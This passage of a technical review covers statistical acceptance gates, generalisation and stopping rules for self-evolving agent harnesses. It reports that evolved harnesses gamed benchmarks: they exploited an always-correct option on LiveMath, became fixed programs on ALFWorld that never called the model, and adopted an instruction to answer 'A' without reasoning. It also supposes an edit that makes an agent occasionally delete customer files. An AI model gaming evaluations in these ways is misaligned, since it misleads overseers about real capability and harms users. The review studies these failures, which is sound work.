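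The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly more because of the choice of test than because of its budget. Gao and colleagues set a generous budget of 50%, spread over 30 rounds. But with 40 tasks, the Hoeffding test requires a measured lead of about 32 points in the first round and 47 in the tenth. The gate made only three commits in 30 runs. A betting test with the same budget would probably have accepted more changes.

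### Does TRUST allow bio-creep?

TRUST compares each candidate only with the previous version, and in these experiments the margin ε was 10 points. Ten commits that each lowered an agent's score by 4 points would take it from 80% to 40% while the false evolution rate stayed at zero. The guarantee therefore allows bio-creep. Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the final gain subtracts these tolerated losses.

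Bio-creep did not appear in the experiments, where the average largest drop was at most 0.27 points in any setting. Short tests may have helped prevent it. A candidate identical to the incumbent ties on all 40 tasks, which raises the evidence to only about 9 under TRUST's formula without the correction for reused tasks. With equal charges, the first round requires 100, so slightly harmful candidates had little chance of passing.

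More data would remove this accidental protection. A candidate that beats the incumbent on 5% of tasks, loses on 10% and ties on the rest is 5 points worse. It would still typically pass the threshold of 100 after about 760 tasks, because the test checks only whether it is less than 10 points worse. A longer run with larger tests should therefore add the safeguard of Feng and colleagues and compare each candidate with earlier versions as well. A smaller margin would also help, although TRUST accepted fewer improvements when Gao and colleagues reduced it.

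### Requiring gains to cover possible losses

Cai and colleagues allow some losses on tasks the agent already solves, but only if gains elsewhere are sure to outweigh them. Their Two-Gate rule sets two thresholds. The candidate's gains on failed tasks must add at least τ to overall success, and its average change on retained tasks, in either direction, must be at most δ. (This δ is a limit on change, not an error budget.) The rule also requires a positive guaranteed gain,

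Δ = τ − e(L) − (1 − Z + e(Z)) × (δ + e(D)),

where Z is the measured failure rate and the three e terms are margins for sampling error in the gain on failed tasks, the failure rate and the change on retained tasks.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, τ is 8 points, δ is 3 points, and the error margins are 2, 2 and 1 points in that order, then the guaranteed gain is 8 − 2 − 0.82 × 4, or about 2.7 points. A candidate can reach the 8 points by raising success on failed tasks by 40 points.

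If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains of all its commits. This again follows from a union bound, so the steps need not be independent. It prevents bio-creep in the overall average, provided the mix of tasks stays the same, but the average can still hide losses in a small group of tasks.

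The rule also has a performance ceiling. It treats the full allowance δ as a possible loss, even when a candidate has done no harm, and the remaining failures must offer enough room for gains to cover it. On the event that its error margins hold, the rule can accept a candidate only if the incumbent's success rate is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − e,

where e is the combined error margin. For an agent graded simply on success or failure, with δ = 5 points and e = 3 points, the ceiling is about 92%. A better agent could still improve, but no improvement would pass.

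Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with a second rule, which subtracts the loss measured on retained tasks instead of the full allowance. If the candidate in the example showed no loss on those tasks, its guaranteed gain would be about 5.2 points with the same error margins. But measurement still takes more test runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. They prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the number of runs any method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining gap.

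### Strict gates in practice

Cai and colleagues' experiment with data-science problems shows that a careful gate can miss many improvements. About a third of the 288 attempted edits mentioned earlier appeared to meet the target, but a gate based on confidence bounds, with 48 tasks per decision, approved only two. One rejected edit later proved to raise success on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points. The gate rejected it because the lower confidence bound for its gain on failed tasks was 3.8 points, below the required 5, although the best estimate was well above 5.

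Long tests can also make a gate impractical. Sengupta built SEA, a coding agent that revises itself. Its edit gate extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to runs in which the agent's changes affect its own data. The gate runs the agent with and without the edit on the same tasks, calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain, and subtracts an allowance for how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards. Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe. The gate can tolerate a small loss in each comparison, so it needs the same safeguard against bio-creep as TRUST.

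Sengupta left this gate out of the main coding runs because it took too long. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for all the other parts together. SEA's reported gains on 52 SWE-bench problems therefore don't show whether its edit gate works.

In a separate run with only the edit gate switched on, the gate accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 problems, compared with 29 for a control run in effectively the same configuration. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. This 7-problem difference is larger than the 5-problem gain from SEA's full set of methods with the same language model, so single runs of this size are weak evidence for that gain.

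### Harm or churn

Much of the disagreement over strict gates comes from counting harmful commits together with churn, meaning commits that leave performance unchanged. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with curves, every screening-only run with a false commit contained at least one harmful change. In their simulations, the stricter budget reduced the number of runs with false commits, but at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false commits were churn. The ordinary 5% gate made a harmful commit in at most one simulated run in 2,000, so the stricter budget gave up real improvements mainly to prevent churn.

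Churn has drawbacks because each commit can make earlier test results out of date, and useless instructions lengthen the prompt. But these drawbacks are usually small compared with the value of a missed improvement, so a loop that mostly produces harmless edits has little reason to limit the probability of making even one false commit.

When some edits do harm, the choice between a permissive and a strict gate depends on how much harm they do. Over one run, for example, a permissive gate might accept ten improvements worth 2 points each, six edits with no effect and two harmful ones, while a strict gate accepts only two of the improvements. The strict gate would gain 4 points. The permissive gate would gain 20 points minus the two losses, so it would finish ahead unless the harmful edits lowered the score by more than 8 points each. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since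 the keep-if-higher gate made many bad commits but accepted enough improvements to finish close to TRUST.

This comparison covers only the end of the run. If the agent is in daily use, a 5-point drop also means 50 fewer solved tasks for every 1,000 it handles before a later edit repairs the damage. A loop that improves a copy offline and releases only the final version avoids this loss, so it can use a more permissive gate.

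All the guarantees described here concern average scores, so they don't rule out rare but severe harms. An edit that raises success by 2 points but makes the agent delete a customer's files once in 10,000 tasks counts as an improvement under every one of them. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. A smaller error budget would not help, because the gate would still measure only average scores. Edits that could cause such harms, for example by changing what the agent may delete, need separate limits on permissions, whatever gate is used for other edits.

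## Whether gains on development tasks carry over to new ones

Even a strict gate tests a change only on sampled tasks, but the change's value depends on the tasks the agent meets later. Suppose a coding agent's score on its development bugs rises from 50% to 60%. The gain may hold for other bugs in the same projects but disappear when the agent works in another programming language. The change may also offer little advantage if the old version could have reached 60% by trying each bug twice. Studies that check only one of these possibilities can reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

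### New tasks of the same kind

The most favourable evidence comes from Self-Harness, the loop in which a model edits its own harness. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three models on three benchmarks, starting from a minimal harness. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations, even on tasks whose traces the proposer never read. The table gives the pass rates on those tasks before and after the loop ran.

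| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The gate also used these tasks to decide which edits to accept, so it is unsurprising that no rate fell, and luck probably inflates the final rates. Some gains are also tiny, such as GLM-5's on SWE-bench Verified, which is one extra success in 66 attempts (two at each of 33 tasks). But selecting edits this way can't explain a rise of 36.7 points on 90 AppWorld tasks. The starting harness was little more than a short prompt with file and shell tools, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

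Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, tested Self-Harness on three established agent harnesses (OpenCode, Codex and Pi) and four benchmarks. They gave the loop 30 tasks per benchmark and held out another 40 to 72 for testing. On the held-out tasks, Self-Harness scored higher than the starting harness in three of the 12 settings, the same in four and lower in five. Meta-Harness, the search system mentioned earlier, scored higher in three, the same in two and lower in seven. Across both methods, the agent got worse in 12 of the 24 comparisons.

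The individual results are noisy because the researchers ran each test task only once. The largest loss, about 10 percentage points, was a drop from 14 to seven solved tasks out of 67. If the methods had no real effect and the settings were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 losses and six gains would occur about a quarter of the time. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the gains failed to carry over than that the methods do harm.

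*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reduced this noise by running every task eight times. It applied four methods to two harnesses on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of customer-service tasks for a bank, which produced 16 evolved agents. Average success on separate test tasks rose for ten of them. The paper's breakdown implies a mean gain of about 2.8 points on the training tasks and 1.6 on the test tasks, so more than half of a small gain carried over, but the test sets had only 27 and 20 tasks.

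All 16 agents also lost some tasks that the original had solved at least once in eight attempts. One banking agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points. Part of this turnover is due to chance. A task that both versions solve 5% of the time has a 45% chance of counting as gained or lost.

Papers on searches that keep several agents also report gains on new tasks. The method in *The View from Nowhere* (2026), which evolves a population of agents, reached 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% on 225 tasks from the coding benchmark Polyglot. Those scores are 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points higher than a rival search's, and most of the tasks were not used in either search.

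### Other kinds of task

Wang and colleagues also tested their 16 agents, unchanged, on benchmarks not used in their evolution. They tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers other kinds of customer service, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. Average success rose for seven agents and fell for nine, and the mean change was close to zero. Seven of the eight Terminal-Bench agents solved more DeepSWE tasks at least once in eight attempts, but six of the eight had a lower average success rate.

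A harness evolved with one model can also help another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a frozen harness that had been evolved with GPT-5.4. On tasks outside the development set, Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.2% with the basic harness to 73.6% with the evolved one.

### More attempts with the old version

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a different team (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked whether the budget for revising a harness would be better spent on extra attempts. They gave each method five runs on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For harness evolution, they used Agentic Harness Engineering without the component that looks up existing harnesses. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini over two repetitions.

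| Use of the budget | Success without tests to check answers | Tasks solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One shared harness, revised between rounds | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness for each task, revised between attempts | 71.8% | 85.6% |

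Revising a shared harness did worse than either method of making more attempts. When tests were available, a single run with the best evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks, only 2.1 percentage points more than with the original harness, even though the loop had used those same tests to revise and select the evolved one.

This comparison favours extra attempts in one respect, because a loop runs its search only once, while making five attempts per task takes five times as many runs on every later task. For 10,000 later tasks, the evolved harness would need 10,000 runs plus 445 for the search, compared with 50,000 runs for repeated attempts. Even a gain of a few points could therefore justify the search, provided that it carries over to those later tasks.

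To test whether gains carry over to new tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using another ten, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution, with changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for the three models. With 34 tasks run twice, one extra success adds about 1.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points.

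Revising the harness worked much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules and goals players must discover, and its score reflects how efficiently an agent acts compared with humans. Within a budget of 2,000 actions, agents that could revise their harness while playing scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote tools for the game they were playing, such as one that compares successive frames, so these results show adaptation to one task rather than transfer to others.

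Extra computing can also hide inside an evolved harness, for example if an edit makes the agent answer five times and take a vote. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate this effect from others by dividing the gain on development tasks into three parts:

- **extra computing:** S(old harness with the new one's computing budget) − S(old harness)
- **shortcuts:** S(new harness) − S(new harness with its shortcuts disabled)
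- **remainder:** S(new harness with its shortcuts disabled) − S(old harness with the new one's computing budget)

Here S is the average score, and a shortcut is a rule that exploits a quirk of the benchmark, such as a stored answer. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains, extra computation explained 14% of the gain on average and shortcuts explained 54%. The procedure removes only the shortcuts it detects, so their share is a minimum and the remainder is an upper limit on general improvement.

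### Why a statistically sound gate can miss the problem

One benchmark in that study, LiveMath, asks multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 development questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option stating this was the right answer every time. All three search methods that Ding and colleagues tested produced harnesses that exploited this pattern.

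Suppose an agent answers 30% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and 60% of the questions include a particular option that is always correct when it appears. An edit that makes the agent choose this option whenever it appears raises its success rate on those questions from 30% to 100%, an overall gain of 42 points. Given enough fresh questions from the same source, PACE, TRUST or a Statistical Gödel Machine would accept the edit. This would not be a statistical error, because the gain on questions from that source is real, but the edit gives no gain on questions without the option.

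In general, if an edit changes success by d(g) on tasks of type g, a gate estimates

Σ s(g) × d(g),

where s(g) is the share of type g among the tasks it samples. Users receive Σ u(g) × d(g), where u(g) is the share among their own tasks. More testing makes the gate's estimate more precise, but it gives no information about a type of task that never appears in the sample.

A held-out set from the same benchmark has the same weakness. One evolved LiveMath harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, evolved harnesses scored almost perfectly on separate test games, but for the two smallest models the harness had become a fixed program that never called the language model.

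Choosing the final version on separate validation tasks raised test scores in 10 of 16 settings and lowered them in 6. Testing on fresh tasks can correct scores inflated by repeated use of a development set, but it can't reveal a shortcut that also works on those tasks.

A loop can sample a broader range of tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so that an edit has to work across several domains. Any guarantee would still cover only the mix of tasks the gate samples.

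### Restraining the search

Another approach is to make benchmark-specific edits harder to propose and keep. In machine learning, regularisation means discouraging a model from fitting quirks in its data. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harnesses in a method called regularised recursive self-improvement.

Each round begins with an edit budget, which limits how many separate changes a candidate may contain. In round t of T, the limit is

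b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)), rounded to a whole number.

In the coding runs, T is 20 and the limit shrinks from four edits to one. Before rounding, it is 2.5 at t = 10 and 1.4 at t = 15. Early candidates can combine changes that work only together, while a late candidate contains a single change, so any difference in score can be attributed to that change.

The proposer also reads a log of earlier edits and their results. If the score has risen by no more than the noise level over three rounds, one of the next two candidates must target parts of the harness that no tested edit has changed. This counters the tendency to keep adjusting the same part.

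A critic, which is also a language model, then reads each candidate's code changes. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the development benchmark. It does this before testing, so such edits never receive a high score that could influence later rounds.

The remaining candidates run on all the development tasks. Xia and colleagues estimated the noise level by running the unchanged harness repeatedly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the noise level was three successes in 178 runs, or 1.7 percentage points. A candidate's score may be no more than this amount below the best score so far, which limits bio-creep, the gradual decline that comes from accepting a series of slightly worse candidates.

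A candidate with a gain above the noise level must also justify its token use. In the coding runs, it may use 10% more tokens than the incumbent, plus 25% for each additional success, so a candidate with seven more successes could use up to 185% more. A gain within the noise level doesn't count in those runs, so a candidate with such a gain needs to use fewer tokens or add a new type of component.

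Finally, a pruner lists parts of the harness whose edits have brought no measured gain in the last four or five rounds, so that the proposer can delete them.

The largest gain on development tasks was 14.1 points, from a harness that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same harness raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 points, about a sixth as much. The largest gain on a benchmark other than the one used for development was 4.7 points (95% interval 2.9 to 7.4) on JobBench, a collection of professional tasks. The harness had been evolved with Claude Opus 4.8 on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. Repeating all the Opus searches from the start changed no score by more than 1.8 points.

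The next table shows how removing the constraints in groups affected scores on the legal tasks used for development, scores on held-out legal tasks, and the average score across JobBench and two other benchmarks of office work.

| Version | Development tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
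| No constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No constraints on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No constraints on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full method | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The full method gained the least on development tasks and the most on other benchmarks. All four evolved versions scored within half a point of one another on the held-out legal tasks, so a test on new tasks of the same kind would hardly have distinguished them.

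The ablations don't show how much the critic or the pruner contributes on its own. The full method also uses 55% more tokens than the original harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that extra computing accounts for part of the gain. Giving the original harness the same computing budget would show how large that part is.

### Early commitment or long optimisation?

Two problems can make an accepted edit disappoint on new tasks. The loop may have accepted it on too few results, which is early commitment, and more tests on the same kind of task would expose the mistake. Or the edit may exploit a real pattern in the development tasks that new tasks lack. This is not early commitment, because more tests on development tasks would only confirm the edit's apparent value.

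The clearest evidence of early commitment comes from *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which the harness can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the study, frontier models wrote their own harness, used it on five development games and revised the whole program twice. Each revision replaced its parent, whether or not it scored higher. The researchers followed 27 such runs and evaluated all three versions from each on 25 games, making 2,025 evaluations. On the 20 games not used during development, the two revisions raised the average score by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the result is consistent with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

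The researchers then chose the version with the highest development score from each run. The average gain on the held-out games rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Each run had only two revisions, so long optimisation is unlikely to explain the weaker original result. Keeping the parent when it scored higher would have avoided some of the damage. But the researchers devised this rule after the runs had finished, and the new interval overlaps widely with the original one.

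The experiments by Xu and colleagues also point to decisions made on weak evidence. Self-Harness had only 20 tasks for finding faults and ten more for checking edits. Their method, HarnessLens, selects test tasks to suit each edit, checks the traces for signs that the edit caused the improvement, then repeats the comparison on mostly different tasks. With OpenCode, it raised success on separate database questions from 37.5% to 45.8%. When the gate used only scores, not traces, success stayed at 37.5%. One candidate had gained 50 points on its small batch of tasks, although the traces showed no task that had succeeded because of the edit.

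An early lucky score may also explain some results in *Beneath the Surface*. A method called A-Evolve ran for 20 generations in each of four settings, but the versions it finally chose came from generations 1, 1, 2 and 4. Three of the four had lower average success than the original over eight runs. If an early version scored well by chance, it would have been hard to displace.

The same study shows why a stricter gate isn't a complete answer. Wang and colleagues replayed the acceptance decisions from 16 searches with a rule that limited losses on tasks the incumbent already solved. The best candidate was kept in 15 searches under the original rules, but in only six under the stricter one. In a separate test, they gave four agents in each of four settings the same opportunity to produce improved versions. The highest-scoring agent never produced the largest average improvement, so editing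 only the current leader can also be premature.

The LiveMath and ALFWorld shortcuts overfit to their benchmarks as a whole, so they work just as well on new tasks from the same benchmark. Much of what Meta-Harness learned in the comparison by Xia and colleagues is also overfitting of this kind. Its final harness included a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark graded answers. Success rose by 2.3 points on held-out legal tasks but by only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. Testing on more legal tasks would have strengthened the case for keeping the method.

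The flat result on Terminal-Bench could come from overfitting, to which Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute it, or from chance in selecting the final version. The loop chose that version on ten validation tasks, each worth 10 points of the score, so chance could easily have decided which version won.

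## How much evidence to gather, how often to change and when to stop

Ten validation tasks are too few to distinguish a 3-point improvement from luck when a loop selects its final harness. Before running a test, a developer can calculate how many tasks it needs and compare the cost of running them with the value of the improvement over the agent's remaining work.

### The size of one test

Suppose a candidate solves 9% of tasks that the incumbent fails, and fails 6% that the incumbent solves. The two versions then get different results on a share q = 15% of tasks, and the true gain d is 3 points. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the test needs about

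n = (z(α)·√q + z(β)·√(q − d²))²/d²

tasks. Here α is the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, β is the chance of missing one with gain d, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842, and n is about 1,030. The test then has 80% power, meaning that it accepts a candidate with this gain four times in five. Each task takes two runs, one per version, so the test uses 2,060 runs.

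An edit that wins 4% of tasks and loses 1% also gains 3 points, but detecting that gain takes only about 340 tasks because fewer chance differences obscure it. If the gain were 1.5 points and q were still 15%, the test would need about 4,120 tasks. Without pairing, if each version attempted its own random sample and solved about half of it, detecting a 3-point gain would take about 3,430 tasks per version.

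This formula is an approximation. The conservative formula by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier guarantees the required power for a Hoeffding test:

n > (2/d²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

A test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 20,000 tasks for the same 3-point gain, because it doesn't account for the two versions tying on 85% of them. An exact test on only the discordant pairs, the tasks where the two versions' results differ, controls false commits just as strictly with a smaller sample. Wu and colleagues used this test for their image classifier.

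Most benchmarks are far too small to detect a 3-point gain. If q is 15%, the smallest gain that a test at the 5% significance level can detect with 80% power is about 10 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 7 points on 200 tasks.

Whether 2,060 runs are worth doing depends on how many future tasks the result will be used for. A 3-point gain means 60 more solved tasks over 2,000 future tasks and 600 more over 20,000. The test adds less than that, because the loop might have chosen correctly without it. If a candidate is equally likely to gain or lose 3 points, accepting it without a test gains nothing on average. With the test, the loop accepts a good candidate four times in five and almost never accepts a bad one. The average gain from testing is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24 solved tasks over 2,000 future tasks, or 240 over 20,000.

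Over 2,000 tasks, the test therefore pays for itself only if a run costs less than about 1.2% of the value of a solved task. Over 20,000 tasks, the limit is about 12%. The coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues cost $1.70 per problem by the end. At that price, a solved task would have to be worth about $146 for the test to pay for itself over 2,000 tasks, or about $15 over 20,000.

Limiting false positives across the whole run requires a lower α, which raises the number of tasks needed. The table uses the 3-point example again, with 80% power throughout.

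| Permitted chance of a false commit | Where the limit comes from | Paired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A limit on each test | 1,030 |
| 2.5% | First test under the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], with δ = 5% | 1,310 |
| 0.25% | A 5% budget split equally over 20 tests | 2,220 |
| 0.045% | Tenth test under the same schedule | 2,880 |

A limit 110 times as strict requires a sample less than three times as large. These figures are for a loop that checks the result once, at the end, rather than using an e-process to stop early.

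### How rarely an agent needs to change

Bandit algorithms such as UCB1 can switch versions after every task. In a batched bandit problem, the algorithm has to choose its plan in advance for a whole batch of tasks and gets the results only at the end of the batch. This is closer to how an agent loop works, and using a few batches is nearly as good as adjusting after every task.

Suppose a few versions have fixed success rates and the batches end after t₁, t₂ and so on up to T tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first batch costs at most t₁ solved tasks. By its end, the loop can drop any version that trails by much more than 1/√t₁. Each task in the second batch therefore costs at most about 1/√t₁, and the whole batch about t₂/√t₁. If every batch is to cost the same amount a, the batches must end at t₁ = a, t₂ = a^(3/2), t₃ = a^(7/4) and so on. With M batches, this gives

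a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

The table shows a for 10,000 tasks.

| Number of batches | Approximate worst-case cost per batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 116 |
| No limit | 100 (total) |

Two batches give the T^(2/3) rate of explore-then-commit. With three, the loop changes its plan after about 190 and 2,700 tasks and already gets most of the possible improvement. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves that on the order of log log T batches are enough to reach the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues had already proved this for two versions in *Batched bandit problems* (2015). In base 2, log log T is only 3.7 for 10,000 tasks and 4.3 for a million.

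More batches help when the gaps between versions are large, because a fully sequential algorithm then needs very little testing. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm whose regret bound is the usual one multiplied by T^(1/B), where T is the number of tasks and B is the number of batches. For 10,000 tasks, this factor is 100 with two batches, 6.3 with five and 2.8 with nine. About log T batches are therefore enough to match adjusting after every task, up to a fixed factor, and any algorithm needs at least on the order of log T/log log T batches to do so.

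These results assume that all versions exist at the start. A loop that writes new versions needs another decision whenever it has a candidate worth testing, and waiting for the end of a long batch would delay a real improvement. The theory still shows that an agent can perform well without reacting to every result.

Switching can also do direct harm, such as leaving the agent with memories that no longer suit the new version. This matters little if success rates are steady, since an algorithm with a few batches switches only a few times. The problem is harder if the rates can change arbitrarily from task to task. An algorithm could then hold each choice for L tasks, which limits it to T/L switches over T tasks but raises its other regret from about √T to √(TL). If each switch loses as much as one failed task, the two losses balance when L = T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). For 10,000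 tasks, that means holding each choice for about 22 tasks, which raises the other regret from about 100 to 464. Ofer Dekel and co-workers proved that no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, when switches are this harmful.

Conservative bandits, which Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff and co-workers analysed in 2016, limit how much performance users can lose during exploration. After every task, total reward must be at least a set fraction of what the incumbent would have achieved. Suppose the incumbent solves 50% of tasks and the agent may lose at most a tenth of that. After the incumbent has solved 450 of 900 tasks, the loop can give 100 tasks to an untested candidate. Even if the candidate fails them all, the total of 450 out of 1,000 is exactly the permitted minimum. If earlier tests have shown that the candidate solves at least 40%, it can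 take as many tasks as the incumbent. When success rates are steady, the extra regret from this safeguard depends mainly on the size of the permitted loss and hardly grows with the number of tasks.

### How much the proposer should read

Every extra task makes the gate's estimate more precise, but more evidence doesn't help the proposer as reliably. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, varied three choices that developers make before a loop starts: the starting program, the length of the traces, and the number of examples used for each edit.

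In one experiment on the starting program, a model tried to improve code that trains machine-learning models, beginning with either one function or a pipeline of separate functions. On a house-price task, the best of five runs beat 75.6% of leaderboard entries when it began with one function and 54.6% when it began with the pipeline. On another task, Spaceship Titanic, the pipeline's best run did better, at 86.6% compared with 72.7%. Average accuracy on that task was almost the same for both (79.65% and 79.69%), so luck could explain the difference between the best runs.

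The second experiment used programs that play Atari games. The model revised the program either after a single action or after a longer stretch of play. Each approach did better in four of the eight games.

In the third experiment, the model revised a prompt and the code that extracts answers, using 1, 3 or 5 examples per edit. All runs had the same number of edits, so runs with five examples per edit used five times as much evidence as those with one. Even so, average accuracy on held-out questions was highest with one example on three tasks, with three examples on three tasks, and with five on only two. On film recommendations, accuracy was 88.9% with one example, 68.3% with three and 81.0% with five. On questions about cause and effect, it was 37.5%, 40.8% and 53.1% respectively. With larger batches, results often improved faster at first and then levelled off. Some of these differences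 could be due to chance, as there were only three runs per setting, but the results don't support a general rule that bigger batches are better.

Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together for an agent that does command-line tasks. The best of 18 combinations solved 12 of 15 test tasks from the TBLite benchmark. In that combination, the proposer saw five tasks per edit and half of each trace. With a tenth of each trace, the agent solved seven tasks, and with full traces it solved six. Nie and colleagues conclude that performance is sensitive to all three choices. But the 18 scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and with only 15 tasks, chance alone could produce one of up to about 13, so the experiment is weak evidence that any particular setting is better.

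Batch size and trace length also compete for space in the proposer's context, the text it can read at once. If the proposer sees B tasks with up to L steps each, the number of tokens is roughly

C = c(code) + B × (c(task) + c(step) × L),

where the c terms are the token costs of the program, one task's description and one logged step. On TBLite, the best compromise was about eight steps per task, two thirds of the ratio c(task)/c(step). The same fraction gave 51 steps on DeepSWE, where descriptions are long compared with steps. There the rule came within 0.8 points of the best of three tested settings at every context size. A rule fitted to DeepSWE worked less well on TBLite, falling 3.8 points short on average and 18.5 points short at one context size. The formula is a reasonable way to choose a first setting, but a developer would still need to test it.

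### Stopping when improvements run out

Most loops run for a fixed number of rounds. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a rule that stops a loop earlier, using the paired results its gate already collects. For each task, X is 1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they tie. The developer sets ε, the smallest expected gain that makes another round worthwhile, which was 1 point in the experiments. The method uses bets like PACE's, but against further progress in the whole search instead of on a single candidate. After each task, a bet multiplies its wealth by

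1 + λ(ε − X),

where λ is between 0 and ½. With λ = ½, a tie multiplies wealth by 1.005, a win for the candidate by 0.505 and a loss by 1.505.

A bet that began in round 1 would lose nearly all its wealth during the early improvements and take a long time to recover. The method therefore starts a new bet every round and keeps the old ones running. The loop stops as soon as any bet's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. The round in which the richest bet started is the estimated change point, when improvements stopped being worthwhile. The loop returns the version it was using just before that round.

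If the incumbent and candidate tie on all 200 tasks in every round, a bet with λ = ½ grows by a factor of 1.005²⁰⁰, or about 2.7, per round and passes 20 in the fourth round. With 40 tasks per round, it would take about 15 rounds. Candidates that do worse than the incumbent trigger the alarm sooner.

Yin and colleagues tested the rule mainly on SkillOpt, a system that revises a document of instructions, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

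| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% |

On SearchQA, the loop returned the version from round 1, which had raised accuracy from 77.21%. On a spreadsheet benchmark where development accuracy was still improving in round 11, the rule never stopped the run. On LiveMath, the rule stopped the run in round 8, whereas the full run accepted an instruction in round 16 to answer "A" without reasoning. The rule cannot detect such a shortcut, and it avoided this one only because progress had stalled earlier.

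Early stopping may slightly reduce test accuracy, although none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy with all three models tested, by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 points. Treated as independent, these results give an average loss of about 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.9. Over 20,000 tasks, a 1.1-point loss means 220 fewer solved tasks, which could matter more than the roughly 11 million tokens saved in the DeepSeek run.

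The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. If every candidate has an expected gain of at least ε, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, which is only 20 rounds here, half the length of the longer runs. The union bound gives a stronger guarantee. While candidates remain worthwhile, each bet has at most a probability δ of ever reaching the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm over 40 rounds is at most 40δ. Keeping this bound to 5% requires raising the threshold to 800, which would delay the alarm from the fourth round to the seventh with 200 tied tasks per round.

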